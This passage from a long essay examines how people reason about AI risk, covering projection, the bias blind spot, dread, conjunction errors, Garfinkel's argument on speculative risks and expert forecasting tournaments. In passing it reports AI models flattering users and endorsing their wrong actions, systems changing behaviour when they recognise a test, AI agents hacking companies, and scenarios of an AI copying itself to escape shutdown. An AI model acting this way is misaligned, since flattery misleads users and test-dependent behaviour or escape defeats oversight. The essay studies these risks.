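If Rao is right, the main argument fails too, since it relies on words like "goal" and "intelligence". But he allows some simple uses of these words. He says a thermostat has intentions in a harmless sense, because it acts to keep a room at a set temperature. The boat had a goal in much the same sense, and so does a chess program, which will beat its owner whether or not it has experiences. The fear depends only on an AI having a goal in this thin sense and a great deal of skill. The victims of the 2026 hacking incidents had to repair the damage regardless of whether the AI agents involved had experiences.

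Rao's readers raised similar doubts. One agreed that imagined superintelligences are monsters made from human traits, but said they could still be real dangers. Another noted that Rao thinks robots with bodies might develop minds, and asked whether he took comfort in believing that nobody would ever build such robots, that they would not want to harm us, or that they would be unable to. Rao puts the chance of reaching that stage at about the chance that ghosts are real, but his complaint about vague words doesn't support such a confident forecast about engineering.

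### Expecting kindness is projection too

Yudkowsky agrees with Pinker that people wrongly attribute human motives to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he mentions old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed that a giant insect would too.

But Yudkowsky applies the point in both directions. He asks readers to picture a vast space of possible minds. All human minds occupy one tiny dot in it because they share a brain design, while two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. So a person who expects a clever machine to be merciful, or to understand that "pick strawberries" doesn't mean "destroy the farm next door", is also using herself as the model. Common sense feels like part of intelligence because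 every intelligent person we have met has some.

He gives an example from biology. Some biologists once expected animals to hold back from breeding when food was short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, repeatedly choosing the colonies with the fewest adults. The beetles kept their numbers down by eating more of one another's eggs and larvae, rather than by holding back from breeding. A person asked to keep a population small would think of having fewer children, and would probably never consider the beetles' method.

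If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker argues, then intelligence brings neither a desire to dominate nor kindness. Pinker teases AI's prophets for not considering that AI might develop "along female lines", solving problems without wanting to hurt anyone. But women's reluctance to kill innocent people also comes from evolution and upbringing, which a machine has not had.

We can't infer how likely a dangerous machine is from how many kinds of mind are possible. Most houses stand even though most possible arrangements of bricks would fall over, because builders don't choose arrangements at random. Yudkowsky shows that something would have to cause an AI to be kind. The people who build AI may be able to do that, and those who expect them to succeed should explain how.

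### Systems that learned from human writing

One possible cause is the training. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, nobody had built a capable system by training it to predict billions of human-written sentences. Modern language models begin that way, and further training rewards them for answers that people like. Their makers are therefore searching close to the human dot in the space of possible minds, at least as far as conversation is concerned. An essay on Edge, the website that published Pinker's, claims more generally that people cannot construct truly alien thinking, because whatever they build will reflect their own goals and values.

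The human model works better for these systems than it did for the boat. A language model can explain what a race is for, and would probably say that driving in circles misses the point. But a system can know what people want without wanting it too, just as a successful con artist understands his victims' wishes without sharing them. Carlsmith reverses Treadwell's mistake and says that AIs will be the ones wearing human costumes, since companies train them to seem human and some may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

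Ordinary use provides evidence of the gap. Clark has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he is going to sell everything and drive out of the state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, and contrasts this with the typical AI reply, "you're absolutely right!" He also reports a 2025 study in which Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. When an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models said the user was not at fault 51% of the time. People flatter each other too, so using ourselves as the model helps us recognise this behaviour, but it would not have let us predict the extent of it in AI models.

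Human writing contains kindness, but it is also full of tyrants, liars and machines that turn on their makers. Pinker may be right that ambition is not inherent to intelligence, but a system could learn to imitate ambition from that writing. If learning from humans makes AI more like us, it might also give AI the traits Pinker thought it would lack.

### Why people miss their own biases

Readers of Pinker and Yudkowsky know about projection in both directions and may expect to avoid it. Experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that they will mostly notice it in other people.

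Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students without using the word "bias". One was taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own tendency to show these biases at 5.31 on average, and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might think they reason better than most Americans, and might be right, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. A smaller gap remained, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport found the same pattern.

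In a further study, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and said how accurate their own ratings had been. Only 24% of the 79 said they had been too generous to themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

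The last study paired strangers, gave them a test of "social intelligence", and told one person in each pair that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. The results were invented. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score thought better of the test. People in those pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own (3.57). Nearly all of this difference came from the high scorers, who readily attributed the low scorers' opinions to their disappointing results. The sample was small, and a second question about "self-protective" tendencies found no reliable difference. But a similar pattern could easily occur with AI. An executive whose company sells AI may see immediately why an illustrator who has lost work dislikes it, but take longer to see how his own income affects his views.

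Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the first two studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. The blind spot appeared again, with a gap of about one standard deviation between how people rated themselves and others. After reading about the effect, only 109 of the 621 people in the largest sample admitted to overrating themselves. Pronin and colleagues had found no blind spot for faults that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, but Chandrashekar and colleagues found a small one.

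Pronin and colleagues think this happens because people cannot observe their own biases at work. A person who wonders whether she is biased looks inward, finds no sign of it, and concludes that she sees things as they are. When other people see the same things differently, she decides that they must be biased. Learning about a new bias then gives her another explanation for their mistakes. Someone who learns about projection from Chiang may therefore get better at noticing it in Musk without getting better at noticing it in herself.

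### Asking about the opposite conclusion

People also judge evidence by whether its conclusion matches what they already believe. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an experiment in which more than 600 people rated research on violent video games. Those who already thought the games were harmful rated the quality of a study that found harm at 4.71 and one that found none at 3.21. Sceptics rated them at 3.36 and 4.15, respectively.

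Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried two remedies for this. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which did little good, perhaps because people already believe they are being fair. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This worked better because it gave people something to check besides their own sincerity.

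A reader who liked Chiang's explanation can compare it with the claim that people expect AI to be harmless because they are picturing a loyal assistant. She will probably answer that where the picture came from doesn't settle what the machines will do. If so, she should give the same answer to Chiang. Similarly, someone who dismisses Clark's warnings because his company gains from seeming powerful should ask whether he would also dismiss Clark's reassurances because his company gains from seeming safe.

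Considering the opposite has limits. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, an experiment on choosing suppliers, it lowered some inflated ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, brief instructions to try to disprove one's own belief did not help the 293 people judging an innocent suspect. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the technique may work partly because people average two answers. Averaging helps someone whose view was too extreme, but it would mislead someone with good reasons for a credence of 0.01 by moving them towards 0.5. It is safer to use the technique to check each argument than to average the conclusions.

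Knowing about a bias sometimes helps. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports success with training that made people aware of their tendency to keep believing a study after learning it was invented. But that training addressed a specific false belief, and nobody can yet identify one about AI in the same way. Asking someone else may help more. According to research reviewed in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people predict more accurately how long a job will take when the job is someone else's. An outsider may also be better at spotting projection.

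### Whether the machine is aware of itself

In his Berkeley speech, Clark compared AI systems that seem aware of being tools to a hammer that comes off the factory line and remarks that it is a hammer. When asked afterwards whether his fear depended on such systems being truly self-aware, he said this was "not load-bearing at all." Whether the behaviour came from real awareness or from an odd imitation of a person, it frightened him because nobody could fully explain or predict it.

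This is a sensible distinction. A car that warns its driver about low fuel has information about its own state, but nobody thinks it feels hunger. Similarly, a system could recognise that it was being tested and change its behaviour without having any experience at all. But Clark does not always keep to the distinction. Elsewhere in the speech he calls AI systems "true creatures" and says that because they are increasingly self-aware, they will surely come to think about how they might want to be designed. If "self-aware" means only that a system has information about itself, it does not follow that the system will want to be designed differently.

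The Edge essay assumes that AI would be dangerous only if it were self-aware. It argues that a self-aware, alien kind of AI would have to evolve, as human minds did, and estimates that this would take roughly a million years. Even if the estimate were right, it would not address Clark's fear, which is about what the systems do. Carlsmith also warns against confusing sentience with the kind of agency that might kill people. An AI could be dangerous without feeling anything, and one with feelings could also be dangerous, as enemy soldiers are.

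People react differently to a machine depending on which mental abilities they think it has. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how far a language model could reason, plan, feel and be conscious. The participants then made a series of decisions and could change their answers after seeing the model's advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more feeling and experience followed it somewhat less. The researchers only measured these beliefs, so something else about the participants might explain the link. However, an experiment by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2012) varied how a computer was described, and people found it more unnerving when they read that it could feel than when they read that it could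 plan.

If these results hold more widely, people's unease is a poor guide to the danger that Clark describes. People are wary of machines that seem to have feelings, although his argument does not depend on machines having feelings. They are more inclined to follow a machine's suggestions if it can reason and plan, even though these abilities would make it hard to stop if it had the wrong goal.

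## How knowing only a little distorts judgements of risk

Most people with an opinion about AI know something about it. They have used a chatbot, read a few articles and perhaps seen a film about killer robots. Psychologists have studied how partial knowledge affects judgements of risk. Some of the effects they found would make people more afraid of AI, and others less.

### Dread, comparison and shallow understanding

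*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises work in which he and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both put nuclear power first, while fifteen professional risk assessors put it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The other groups must have been considering something besides annual deaths, because they ranked nuclear power first even though they estimated that it killed very few people in a typical year.

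Slovic asked people about the qualities of each hazard to find out what shaped their judgements of risk. A hazard scored high on "dread" if people felt they could not control it and thought it could kill many people at once. It scored high on "unknown" if it was new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal together predicted the League members' and students' risk rankings almost perfectly.

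Superhuman AI, as people who fear it describe it, would score high on both dread and unknown. Slovic's results suggest they would fear it more than a familiar hazard with the same expected death toll. But someone who thinks of AI as the program that tidies up her emails will find little to dread, and the same results suggest she will be calm. Counting yearly deaths, as the professionals do, works well for cars and X-rays, but it gives a score of zero to any catastrophe that has not happened yet.

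Slovic also noticed that a small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm people more than a train crash that kills many, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. This can be reasonable, since people learn much more about AI agents the first time one breaks into a company's computers than they learn about trains from another crash.

People also tend to avoid bets when they don't know the odds. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that they do so mainly when they can compare the vague bet with a clearer one. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, describe one of the experiments, in which 141 Stanford students considered a ticket that would win $100 if they drew a poker chip of the right colour from a bag. Bag A held 50 red chips and 50 black ones, while Bag B held 100 red and black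 chips in an unknown mixture. Students who considered both bags would pay $24.34 on average for a ticket on Bag A and only $14.85 for one on Bag B. Students who considered just one bag would pay about the same for either, averaging $17.94 for Bag A and $18.42 for Bag B.

Later experiments give this idea mixed support. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that people paid less for the vague bet even without a comparison, though a comparison widened the gap. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, tested 93 people and found no support for the idea. Arlo-Costa and Helzner gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon a questionnaire that began with a single bag and a $55 prize. In one pair of groups, one group offered $15.33 for the known mixture and the other offered $5.42 for the unknown one, before either had answered a question about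 another bag. The researchers gave each version to whole classes, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the classes. Comparison probably increases people's dislike of vague bets, but it is less certain that comparison creates the dislike.

With AI, the effect depends on what people compare. A voter who thinks about AI alongside cars, whose dangers she knows well, may become more wary of AI. A donor who compares research on AI safety with malaria nets, whose benefits researchers have measured, may decide not to fund the research, and so do less about AI. Neither reaction shows how probable the voter or the donor thinks a disaster is. Similarly, the students who offered little for a ticket on Bag B would presumably have offered just as little for the other colour, although one of the two colours had to win.

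Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) propose in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* that people dislike betting on questions they know little about mainly when they think the answers are knowable. If so, someone who believes engineers already know whether AI is safe may feel more uneasy about it than someone who believes nobody can know.

Partial knowledge can also feel like full understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain the items. They overestimated their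 understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker "works" but only wants to know how to connect her phone. This mistake is especially easy to make with AI, because anyone can use a language model by typing ordinary sentences.

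The illusion can strengthen whichever view a person already holds. Someone who is sure that people could simply unplug a dangerous machine may never have asked who would notice the danger, which of several data centres to shut down, or what else would stop working. Someone who is sure that the machine would copy itself elsewhere first may never have asked where it would find enough suitable computers, or how it would use them unnoticed. Both would probably become less confident if they tried to write out the steps, though each will find it easier to see the gaps in the other's account. The experiments measured how well people thought they understood, so they don't show which view is closer to the truth.

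### Why detailed stories seem probable

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

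A story in which an invasion leads to a break in relations cannot be more probable than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both events happen. But a break is hard to picture without a stated reason, and the invasion provides one. People who judge probability by how easily they can picture an event will therefore rate the story as more probable than the break alone.

An AI that persuades a laboratory to make a deadly virus can seem more likely than an AI that somehow causes human extinction, although the first is only one way the second might happen. Detail can also make reassuring stories seem more likely than they are. In one such story, engineers notice that a machine is behaving oddly, they tell their managers, the managers withdraw it, the engineers find the fault, and the next version is safe. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the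 chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Writing down a number for each step is a partial remedy. Rose Hadshar's summary of AI forecasts includes Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build the worrying kind of AI system affordably, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that systems that do not seek power would be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway. He gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in ways that did great damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth. Three of the four figures are well above a half, but multiplying all four gives only about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%.

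The opposite mistake is to reject the general claim after finding a flaw in one scenario. If there were ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Forecasters in Hadshar's summary mentioned nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, so showing that nanobots are impossible would rule out only one of these. An objection that applies to many scenarios is stronger. Some of the same forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the resources needed to kill them. This is evidence against extinction by most routes, but much weaker evidence that most people would survive.

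How the parts of an argument fit together therefore matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave three separate arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable. In one, personal AI assistants protect people from manipulation, much as a spam filter protects them from spam. If that argument fails, the other two may still hold. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joined his premises in a single long argument that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. One premise was that guaranteed safety would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more. A listener who rejected that premise would have less reason to accept the rest.

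Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47). This difference is little evidence of which side is right, because an extra premise weakens an argument if the conclusion depends on it but strengthens the argument if the conclusion can stand without it. In about three-quarters of the arguments, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, so listeners who were convinced may not have noticed everything they were accepting.

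### Garfinkel's argument about risks that are hard to study

People who study threats to human survival often worry most about the threats that are hardest to study. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would destroy humanity's long-term potential within about a century. He gave AI 10%, engineered pandemics about 3.3%, and nuclear war and climate change 0.1% each. He also gave about 3.3% to man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, which by definition no one can investigate. He called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book."

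Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that even perfectly rational people would worry more about risks they understand poorly. Climate scientists have well-tested models, records of how past changes in temperature affected living things, and exact concepts such as sea level. Those who study the danger from AI have loose analogies, abstract arguments that use vague words such as "intelligence", experiments on systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and a single case of evolution producing a highly intelligent species. Even if AI is nearly harmless, Garfinkel finds it hard to see how anyone could become confident of that.

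Suppose someone has just heard that climate change and AI might each end humanity. She gives each a 10% chance of being a major risk, meaning one with a high chance of ending humanity. She can study climate change until she knows whether it is a major risk, but she can learn nothing about AI, however much she studies it. She therefore thinks there is a 90% chance she will find that climate change is not a major risk, and a 10% chance she will find that it is.

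| Result of the study | Chance of this result | Her credence that climate change is a major risk | Her credence that AI is a major risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change cleared | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Climate change confirmed | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Average over both results | | 10% | 10% |

Her average credence about climate change after the study is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%, the same as before. It has to be the same, because if she expected the study to lower her credence on average, she should lower it now. But the average combines a large chance of a small fall with a small chance of a large rise, so nine times out of ten AI will end up at the top of her list, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

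Garfinkel adds that this works only if the list of serious candidates is short. He mentions six, including nanotechnology and overpopulation. If AI is the only one that nobody can study, and each of the other five has an independent 90% chance of being cleared, all five will be cleared 59% of the time. With twenty other risks instead of five, all would be cleared only 12% of the time, and usually at least one confirmed danger would rank above AI.

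A person's worry about AI may come partly from ignorance, but that alone is not a reason to ignore it. One of Garfinkel's readers suggested that people might spend more time on uncertain risks but should not fear them more. Garfinkel answered with an example involving two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays out, and otherwise it never does. A player who pulls the lever cannot see whether she has won. The first machine has a model number, so she can phone the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The second has no markings. If she learns that the first never pays, she should play the second, because a 10% chance of winning is better than none.

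Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous and puts it at the top of her list of worries. A precaution whose downside is 4% of the harm it would prevent is worth taking at those odds, but pointless once the danger has been ruled out. Nine times out of ten, a better-informed historian will say, correctly, that she worried too much about AI, but she will still have made no mistake. She would make one if she treated AI's place at the top of her list as further evidence that AI was dangerous.

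Another reader objected that 10% is too high a starting figure. Many things make people think "hm, maybe" when they first hear about them, and this reader expected about 99% of them to look implausible later. If he would then give each of those a credence of 1%, and would be certain of disaster in the remaining 1% of cases, his present credence should be:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, or about 2%

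Garfinkel agreed that his 10% was somewhat arbitrary. He had meant it only for the most plausible ideas, and said that a credence below 1% was reasonable for most alarming ones, such as human extinction following a collapse in honeybee numbers. Someone who first read *The Population Bomb* around 1970 and saw how many experts took it seriously might reasonably have started near 10%, even though the fear turned out to be wrong.

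His main point still holds with the lower figure, but less strongly. The probability of a danger that seems safe after study now falls from 2% to 1%, while that of a danger nobody can study stays at 2%. The opaque danger still usually ranks first, but it is only twice as likely, and a precaution whose burden equals 4% of the harm is no longer worth taking.

Much therefore depends on whether AI is among the most plausible candidates. The reader who proposed 2% accepted that the continued worry of many people who had thought hard about a risk could easily justify 10%. Garfinkel's argument gives a reason to be careful with that inference. If studying a danger can't rule it out, the people who study it will keep worrying whether or not it is real, so their continued worry is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if their research could have reassured them.

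Garfinkel also thinks that priors matter most where evidence is scarce. Some people seem to start near 50% and ask what evidence shows that AI will not kill everyone, while others start low and wait to be persuaded. The two groups can see the same evidence and still reach very different estimates. It is unclear whether any starting figure can be justified. One reader thought that 50% might be reasonable for any technology more powerful than people, because it is easier to predict that AI will become very powerful than what it will then do. But there is no record of such technologies to check that figure against. Garfinkel says his argument has little force for people who think the existing case for AI risk is already close to decisive.

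### Whether people who know more fear less

If fear of AI came mostly from ignorance, AI experts should be less afraid than other well-informed people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that allows a rough comparison. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity up to 2100. Some were experts on AI or on another of the dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions.

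This appears to be the study behind the extinction estimates that Hanson quoted, although Hadshar gives the median AI expert's figure as 3% rather than 3.9%. The experts, who knew the most about AI, were more worried than the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

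The superforecasters' ranking of dangers gives some support to Garfinkel. They thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, followed by nuclear war at 0.074%. They put natural dangers such as asteroids, whose risk astronomers and geologists can estimate from a long record, at 0.0043%. But for catastrophes short of extinction, they ranked nuclear war, at 4%, above AI, so they were not simply ranking dangers by how hard they are to study.

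The organisers put people into teams and offered cash prizes for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Some of the reasons may have been practical. One participant said a single early forecast had taken him about 90 minutes, and by the time teammates replied to his notes, often more than a week later, he had forgotten most of his reasoning. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions and wished for phone calls.

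More intensive discussion did little to reduce disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion brought the two sides little closer. In their own study, opposing speakers on extinction disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts, which would explain why exchanging facts had so little effect.

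The superforecasters and the experts disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do once people had built it, and less about whether the technology would get that far. After the tournament, organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this assumption, the experts' figure was six times as high.

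The public's views are less settled. In a survey connected with the tournament, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, but the organisers had not tested this. A median of 3% may therefore partly reflect how they asked the question.

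Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, but by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about extinction, so it does not show which group's long-run forecasts to trust.

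The two groups did differ on AI progress, which both underestimated. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. This is some reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI improves, although four related tests are limited evidence. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen fuel and on machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

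Experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

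A few months later, AI again progressed faster than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models before the survey closed in May.

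These errors affect estimates of the risk because experts expect faster progress to be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Someone who accepts both figures, considers only these two cases for simplicity, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should give the catastrophe a 3.6% chance overall. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 50% because of the experts' record, her estimate should rise to 6%, even though she has learned nothing new about whether people can control AI.

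The same surveys show that people who know more can be both more hopeful and more fearful. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, and the median member of the public at only 35%. A person can reasonably expect a technology to do a lot of good and also to cause a serious accident, as most people do with aeroplanes. The public's gloomier view of AI therefore doesn't mean that people expect more disasters than the experts do.

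### Who becomes an expert

Experts may also be more worried than the public because worried people are more likely to become experts. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are afraid of AI, and that learning about it changes nobody's mind. If 20% of the frightened people and 4% of the others go on to study AI risk, the town will have 56 researchers. Twenty of them, or 36%, will be afraid, compared with 10% of the whole town. Now suppose that 1% of the frightened people and 5% of the others take jobs building AI. Only one of the 46 builders will be afraid. A journalist who interviewed both groups would find fear much more common among the researchers than among the builders, even though nothing either group had learned caused the difference.

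Real careers don't always follow this pattern. Some people build AI because they are afraid of it and think they can make it safer than their rivals would, and some researchers who started out worried lose interest when they stop worrying. If they leave, the researchers who remain will be more worried on average, even though study has reassured many who passed through the field.

The tournament shows signs of this kind of selection. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement treat human extinction as a leading concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because spending months debating human extinction with strangers was more unusual for them than for people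 who already forecast as a hobby.

Nuclear war is a useful comparison because its dangers have been familiar for decades. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from it at 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' figure. The AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In both cases, the people who study the danger rated it much higher, which suggests that part of the gap over AI has little to do with AI. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which is consistent with some people seeing the world as more dangerous in general.

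The experts could still be right despite selection, and selection cannot explain a change in the same people's views over time. In 2025, and again nine months later, the institute's panel asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate from 1 to 10 how important AI would be by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but these ratings measured importance rather than danger. To find out whether learning about AI makes people more or less afraid, researchers would have to ask people how dangerous they think it is before they start studying it and again some years later, including those who stopped studying it.

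## What follows from not knowing what will happen

Nobody knows what machines much more capable than people will do. Some people conclude from this that there is no reason to worry, and others that the danger must be large. Both views appear among readers of AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. After the two argued that nobody can estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity, one reader replied that they had more or less proved the risk was real. Another said that most arrangements of atoms contain no humans, so a person with no idea how AI will arrange the atoms should think doom very likely.

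Not knowing whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous is not evidence that it is safe or that it is deadly. Most people see this at once, but the mistake of treating ignorance as evidence is harder to spot with AI, because some arguments on each side mix ignorance with real knowledge.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen gives the best-known version of the calmer view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People were no better at predicting the effects of fire or fossil fuels. An early human could have correctly predicted that fire would burn down houses and kill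 people, but would have been wrong to conclude that humans should do without it.

Cowen also argues that a disaster is easier to describe than a future in which millions of people adjust to a new technology and mostly get by, because destroying things is easier than creating them. The longer someone reasons about the future from a blank page, the more complete the disaster looks, while the alternative stays vague. Cowen calls this an "illusion of predictability." He recommends "radical agnosticism," the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction.

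If long reflection makes most people gloomier whether or not AI is dangerous, the gloom of those who have reflected longest is weak evidence of danger. But this only undercuts their gloom as evidence and doesn't show that AI is safe. Someone who discounts every long argument for doom should return to the probability they gave doom before hearing those arguments, and Cowen doesn't say what that should be. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying that he has never been convinced AI will destroy the world, which is a weaker claim than being convinced that it won't.

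Some people ask Cowen whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Most Americans alive today have known neither war at home nor radical technological change, and he thinks this calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI. A country that holds back also faces an unknown future, perhaps one in which China leads. This makes his agnosticism more consistent, because it covers slowing down as well as going ahead. But it gives less support to his conclusion that "we should take the plunge", because someone who can't foresee the results of either choice has no reason to prefer one. Cowen prefers going ahead because he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably and thinks AI could help with other threats to humanity. Both reasons depend on forecasts about a radical technology, which he says nobody is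 good at making.

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* objects that engineers can tell a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can foresee the long-term effects of nuclear power. So we may be able to predict that a machine will escape its makers' control without predicting the next century. Cowen could fairly reply that nobody has a blueprint of a superhuman machine, as engineers do of a reactor.

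Cowen mainly objects to drastic measures. He supports work on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want, and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

### The alien starship

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy, as he describes it, is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He thinks people made the same mistake about capable AI. They had no idea when it would arrive, took this to mean that it was far off, and were surprised when it came soon.

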